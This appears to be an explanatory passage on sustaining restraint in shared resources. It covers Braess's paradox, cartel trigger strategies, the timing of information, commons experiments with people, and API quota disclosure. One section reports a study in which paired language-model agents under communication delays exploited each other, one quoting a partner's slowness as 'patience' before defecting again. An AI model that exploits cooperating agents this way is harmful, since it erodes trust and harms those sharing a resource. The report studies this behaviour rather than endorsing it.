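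In a small example, forty drivers travel from one town to another by either of two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on route A and last on route B. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes. A navigation app then shows everyone a shortcut that takes no time and connects the end of route A's narrow stretch to the start of route B's. A narrow stretch never takes more than 40 minutes, so each driver prefers it to a wide one. All 40 take both narrow stretches, and the trip now takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 85 minutes.

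Acemoglu and colleagues proved that drivers who learn of more roads can't end up worse off in this way if the network has one of a class of simple layouts, which they call "series of linearly independent" networks. In any other layout, some combination of travel times causes the paradox. The simple class includes roads that run from start to finish without meeting, like the two in the driving experiment, and a choice between two servers has the same layout.

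The paradox doesn't explain the results of Ezaki and colleagues, who cite it as a reason why better information may not help a group. It concerns drivers who have all settled on the best route they know, whereas the agents that crowded server A, or stayed on the slow road, could each have done better by switching alone. They did badly because identical agents reacted identically to the same message, and different private numbers can help with that.

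The paradox itself could affect agents whose jobs pass through several services in turn, because those services can be arranged like the network with the shortcut. Random numbers wouldn't fix this. An agent whose number sent it back to the old route would take 85 minutes instead of 80, so it would have good reason to ignore the number.

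## Telling other users' overuse from chance

A driver who could save time by leaving an assigned route might still keep to it if other drivers would respond by leaving theirs. Users of a shared resource often limit their use for a similar reason, because they expect others to overuse it if they do. This threat works only if the others can notice overuse. When they can't see the resource or one another clearly, they can mistake overuse for bad luck.

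Suppose the fish in GovSim's lake multiplied by a different factor each month, and nobody announced the catches. Five fishers agree to take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100, and a month later the lake holds 80. All five may have kept the agreement and the remaining 50 tons grew by a factor of only 1.6, or one of them may have taken 20 tons and the remaining 40 doubled. The other four can't tell which. GovSim avoids this problem by fixing the growth rate and reporting every catch, but agents in an organization-wide API pool have neither a fixed limit nor reports of each other's use. If they start getting refusals, another agent may have sent a burst of requests, or the provider may have lowered the limit.

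### Punishing bad luck

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel, whose members agree to produce less so that the price stays high. Each member sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could result from weak demand or from another member secretly producing more than agreed. In the model, members keep to the agreement until the price falls below a trigger level. They then all compete with each other for $T$ periods before returning to the agreement.

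Users of a shared resource could do the same by holding back until a bad public signal, such as a poor catch, and then overusing for $T$ rounds. Say that restraint pays each user 1 per round and general overuse pays 0. A bad signal has probability $q$ when everyone holds back and $q'$ when one user overuses. As with the energy reserve, $\gamma$ is the weight a user puts on the next round relative to the present one. At the start of a period of restraint, a user can expect a total of

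$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-q)V + q\gamma^{T+1}V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma+q(\gamma-\gamma^{T+1})}$$

Overusing once brings an extra gain $g$ now but makes a punishment more likely. It doesn't pay as long as

$$g \le (q'-q)(\gamma-\gamma^{T+1})V$$

The table uses $\gamma = 0.95$. The average payoff is $(1-\gamma)V$, which would be 1 if restraint never broke down.

| Bad signal if all hold back | Bad signal if one overuses | Punishment | Largest gain that restraint survives | Average payoff |
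|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5 rounds | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 15% | 5 rounds | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 15% | Permanent | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0% | 100% | 5 rounds | 4.30 | 1.00 |

In the last row, everyone can see exactly what each user takes. The second row is closer to a large commons, where one fisher's overuse barely changes the signal. An extra 10 tons is a fifth of the total catch when five fishers take 10 tons each, but a fiftieth when 50 do.

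As long as the condition holds, nobody in this model ever cheats, and every punishment follows a bad signal that arose by chance. Restraint lasts ten rounds on average and then breaks down for five. The users could work out that nobody cheated, but they have to punish anyway, because they would gain by cheating if bad signals went unpunished. Real users might well prefer to forgive, which would undermine the threat.

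The punishment also suits a capacity better than a stock, because five months of overuse could leave a lake with no fish, which would make the punishment permanent even if the fishers didn't want that.

### Why later news can help

Reporting signals sooner can make restraint harder to sustain. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares faster reporting with making the partners more patient and with letting them change their actions more often. All three changes have the same effect when partners can observe one another perfectly. When they can't, more patience still helps, but faster reporting and more frequent changes of action reduce cooperation among partners who are already patient.

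False alarms explain this. When users get a signal every round, deterring a gain of $g$ makes them lose at least $gq/(q'-q)$ per round to undeserved punishments. If overuse raises the chance of a bad signal from $q = 10\%$ to $q' = 15\%$, that loss is $2g$. Deterring a gain of 0.15 therefore takes away 0.30, which leaves the average payoff of 0.70 in the table. More patience doesn't reduce this loss, and users can't deter a gain above 0.5, because the punishments would use up everything they earn from restraint.

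Now suppose users receive the signals for two rounds together and punish only if both are bad. The chance of this is 1% if everyone holds back and 1.5% if one user overuses in one of the rounds. Overuse still makes punishment 50% more likely, but the same punishment now deters overuse in both rounds, so false alarms reduce the average payoff per round by about half as much. The punishment has to be much longer because it happens so rarely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a punishment of 45 rounds deters overuse that would gain a user up to 0.15, and leaves an average payoff of 0.85.

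Less patient users can't do this. At $\gamma = 0.95$, even permanent punishment after two bad signals deters overuse only when the gain from it is at most 0.08, compared with 0.33 when each signal arrives separately. Users also mustn't learn the first signal early. If they knew it was good, they could overuse freely in the second round, because no punishment could follow.

That last condition would be hard to meet for an API, because a provider could publish its refusal statistics once a week, but each agent would still see its own refusals immediately. In a fishery, holding back news carries a further risk, which this model leaves out because it assumes that every round offers the same payoffs. Fishers who wait two months for a tonnage figure could empty the lake without anyone cheating.

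Another way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to punish only the likely offender. Levine and colleagues (1994) proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that patient enough players can sustain full cooperation if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. A list of individual catches meets this condition, but the tonnage of fish left in a lake doesn't, because an extra 10 tons of catch lowers it equally whoever took them.

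### What people do when they can see one another

Experiments with people show that information about individual use can help or harm a commons. In Janssen's *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (2013), groups of five students moved around a shared on-screen grid, collecting tokens worth two cents each. Empty cells were more likely to grow a new token when neighboring cells held tokens, and a completely empty grid stayed empty. In nine groups, students saw the whole grid and everyone on it. In another 13, each student saw only what was within six cells. Each group played six four-minute periods and could exchange text messages before three of them.

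Limited vision seemed to help at first, as groups emptied the grid more slowly and collected more tokens in the first period. Janssen suggests that many people cooperate only as long as others do, and that with limited vision they took longer to notice somebody harvesting fast. The evidence for this early advantage is weak (p = 0.08), and limited vision had no significant overall effect in a model of all six periods.

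Limited vision became a disadvantage as the game continued. The table shows the estimated change in a group's harvest for each additional period under the same conditions.

| | Whole grid visible | Limited vision |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | +52 tokens | +20 tokens |
| Without messages | −6 tokens (not significant) | −30 tokens |

The groups made similar agreements regardless of how much players could see. They usually decided to leave isolated tokens alone and to divide the grid into five areas. But players with limited vision took more isolated tokens when nobody else was near enough to see them, especially in periods with messages, when they had just agreed not to. This may be partly because players with no one nearby were in emptier parts of the grid. A few groups monitored one another by gathering in the middle of the screen at the start, where they could check that everybody was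 waiting for the tokens to grow.

Limited vision hid both tokens and people, so the experiment can't show which effect mattered more. Villena and Zecchetto (2011), in *Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons*, changed only what people knew about one another. Students in Chile, in groups of eight, each divided 30 tokens between a shared resource and a private investment in each of 20 rounds. In three groups, students saw their group's total use and their own earnings. In three others, they also saw how much each person had used and earned. Students couldn't talk to or punish one another.

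The groups that saw individual figures used the resource more. Their use was about midway between the Nash equilibrium and the point where the shared resource yields no more than the private investment, while the other groups were close to the equilibrium. Villena and Zecchetto attribute the difference to imitation. As long as the shared resource yields more per token than the private investment, whoever puts in the most earns the most, so anyone who copies the top earner uses the resource more, which lowers the return per token for everybody.

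There were only six groups, three in each condition. The main statistical tests averaged the groups in each condition and treated the rounds as the sample, which gives little information about how much groups differ. In the last ten rounds, each of the three groups with individual figures used more than any of the other three. If the figures made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 20.

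The two experiments are compatible, because Janssen's groups could use what they saw to check whether people kept their promises. The Chilean students had no promises to check, so they mainly learned from the figures that taking more earned more. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, a later study by Janssen, Tyson and Lee, found that restricting communication affected groups' performance more than limiting information did. GovSim's fishers have both communication and information.

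Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), reports that isolated, anonymous people overharvest in the laboratory, and that letting them talk reduces this. She ended the lecture by stressing that resources in good condition have users with a long-term interest who "invest in monitoring", according to Mongabay's *Can Elinor Ostrom’s revolutionary ideas halt climate change, improve people’s livelihoods* (2014). *Popular information*, a summary of her work on the Nobel Prize website, reports that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them, and that many people will pay to punish free-riders.

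This may be because neighbors who fish the same water know what a bad season looks like, so they are less likely than an outside inspector to mistake one for cheating. But field studies can't easily show that monitoring preserved the resource, because users may put more effort into monitoring a resource that is still worth protecting.

### Two language models and a late reply

Late information can weaken mutual enforcement even when it is accurate. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The two agents in each pair ran on the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.

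The game lasted 60 seconds, and each agent chose every second whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each agent 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1, while an agent that defected against a cooperator got 5. A changed choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents' prompt gave the delay and an instruction to maximize their own reward, but no suggestion to exploit the delay. It also assigned both agents the same personality, which was agreeable, neurotic and not very conscientious.

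Over ten trials at each delay, mutual cooperation for both models was highest with no delay, fell sharply at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other followed the opposite pattern, and mutual defection hardly changed. These shares come from the last 20 seconds of each game.

Some agents misread a late reply as tolerance. With a five-second delay, one wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then defected again. Both agents had the same delay, so the agent wasn't taking advantage of a slower partner. Like the beer-game players, it knew about the delay but didn't take it into account.

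Nishimoto and colleagues think two effects produce the U shape. A delay makes defection more tempting because retaliation comes later. But these agents mostly copied each other's last visible move and soon returned to cooperating, so one defection could start a chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation. Long delays slow these chains. A simple simulation with both effects reproduced the pattern.

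The payoffs alone would instead predict that purely self-interested agents cooperate least at the longest delay. Suppose an agent decides at the start to defect against a cooperator that retaliates for the rest of the game. With a five-second delay, the defector gains 2 points a second for 5 seconds and then loses 2 a second for 50, ending 90 points worse off. With a 20-second delay, it gains for 20 seconds and loses for 20, so it breaks even.

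Cooperation may have recovered largely because the game was short. At a 20-second delay, an agent could defect and suffer retaliation, but the game ended before the chain of retaliation could continue. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so by the time retaliation arrived, the switch that provoked it was no longer in the record. A longer game with a longer history would test whether cooperation really recovers.

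The U shape also differs from the benefit that Pearce and colleagues found. In their model, a delay helps because it lets partners judge several noisy signals together. Nishimoto and colleagues' agents received exact reports of each other's moves, so they had no false alarms to avoid. Agents sharing an API would face both problems, because they would see signs of overuse late and be unsure whether overuse had caused them.

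### What a provider could disclose

A provider can remove much of this uncertainty by publishing each customer's request count, which it needs anyway to enforce a quota. Customers could then distinguish heavy use by others from a fault in the service. But this might not lead to restraint. The customers of a public API are mostly strangers who have made no agreement with each other, and retaliating by sending more requests would hurt everyone. They might also copy the heaviest user, as the Chilean students seem to have done.

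Publishing usage records would greatly reduce privacy. A minute-by-minute record of a company's requests could show competitors when it launched a product and how fast the product was growing. Replacing names with numbers would do little to protect a large customer with a recognizable pattern of use. In an auction, published records could also help bidders enforce a secret agreement to keep their bids low, much like Green and Porter's cartel.

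A provider could disclose the cause of a shortage without revealing anything about individual customers. In the example where overuse raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 15%, suppose equipment failures account for 8 percentage points in both cases. If the provider announced these failures, users could ignore the bad signals they caused, and the chance of an unexplained bad signal would be 2% with restraint and 7% with overuse. A five-round punishment would then deter gains of up to 0.20 instead of 0.15, and the average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.92. Anthropic's separate error code for an overloaded service already provides some of this information. But users would have to trust the provider's account, and a provider may prefer to blame its own faults on high demand.

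Privacy is less of an obstacle within one organization, which can log every agent's requests and show each agent how much the others use. But an organization that controls its agents can also cap their use directly, so it doesn't need them to police one another.
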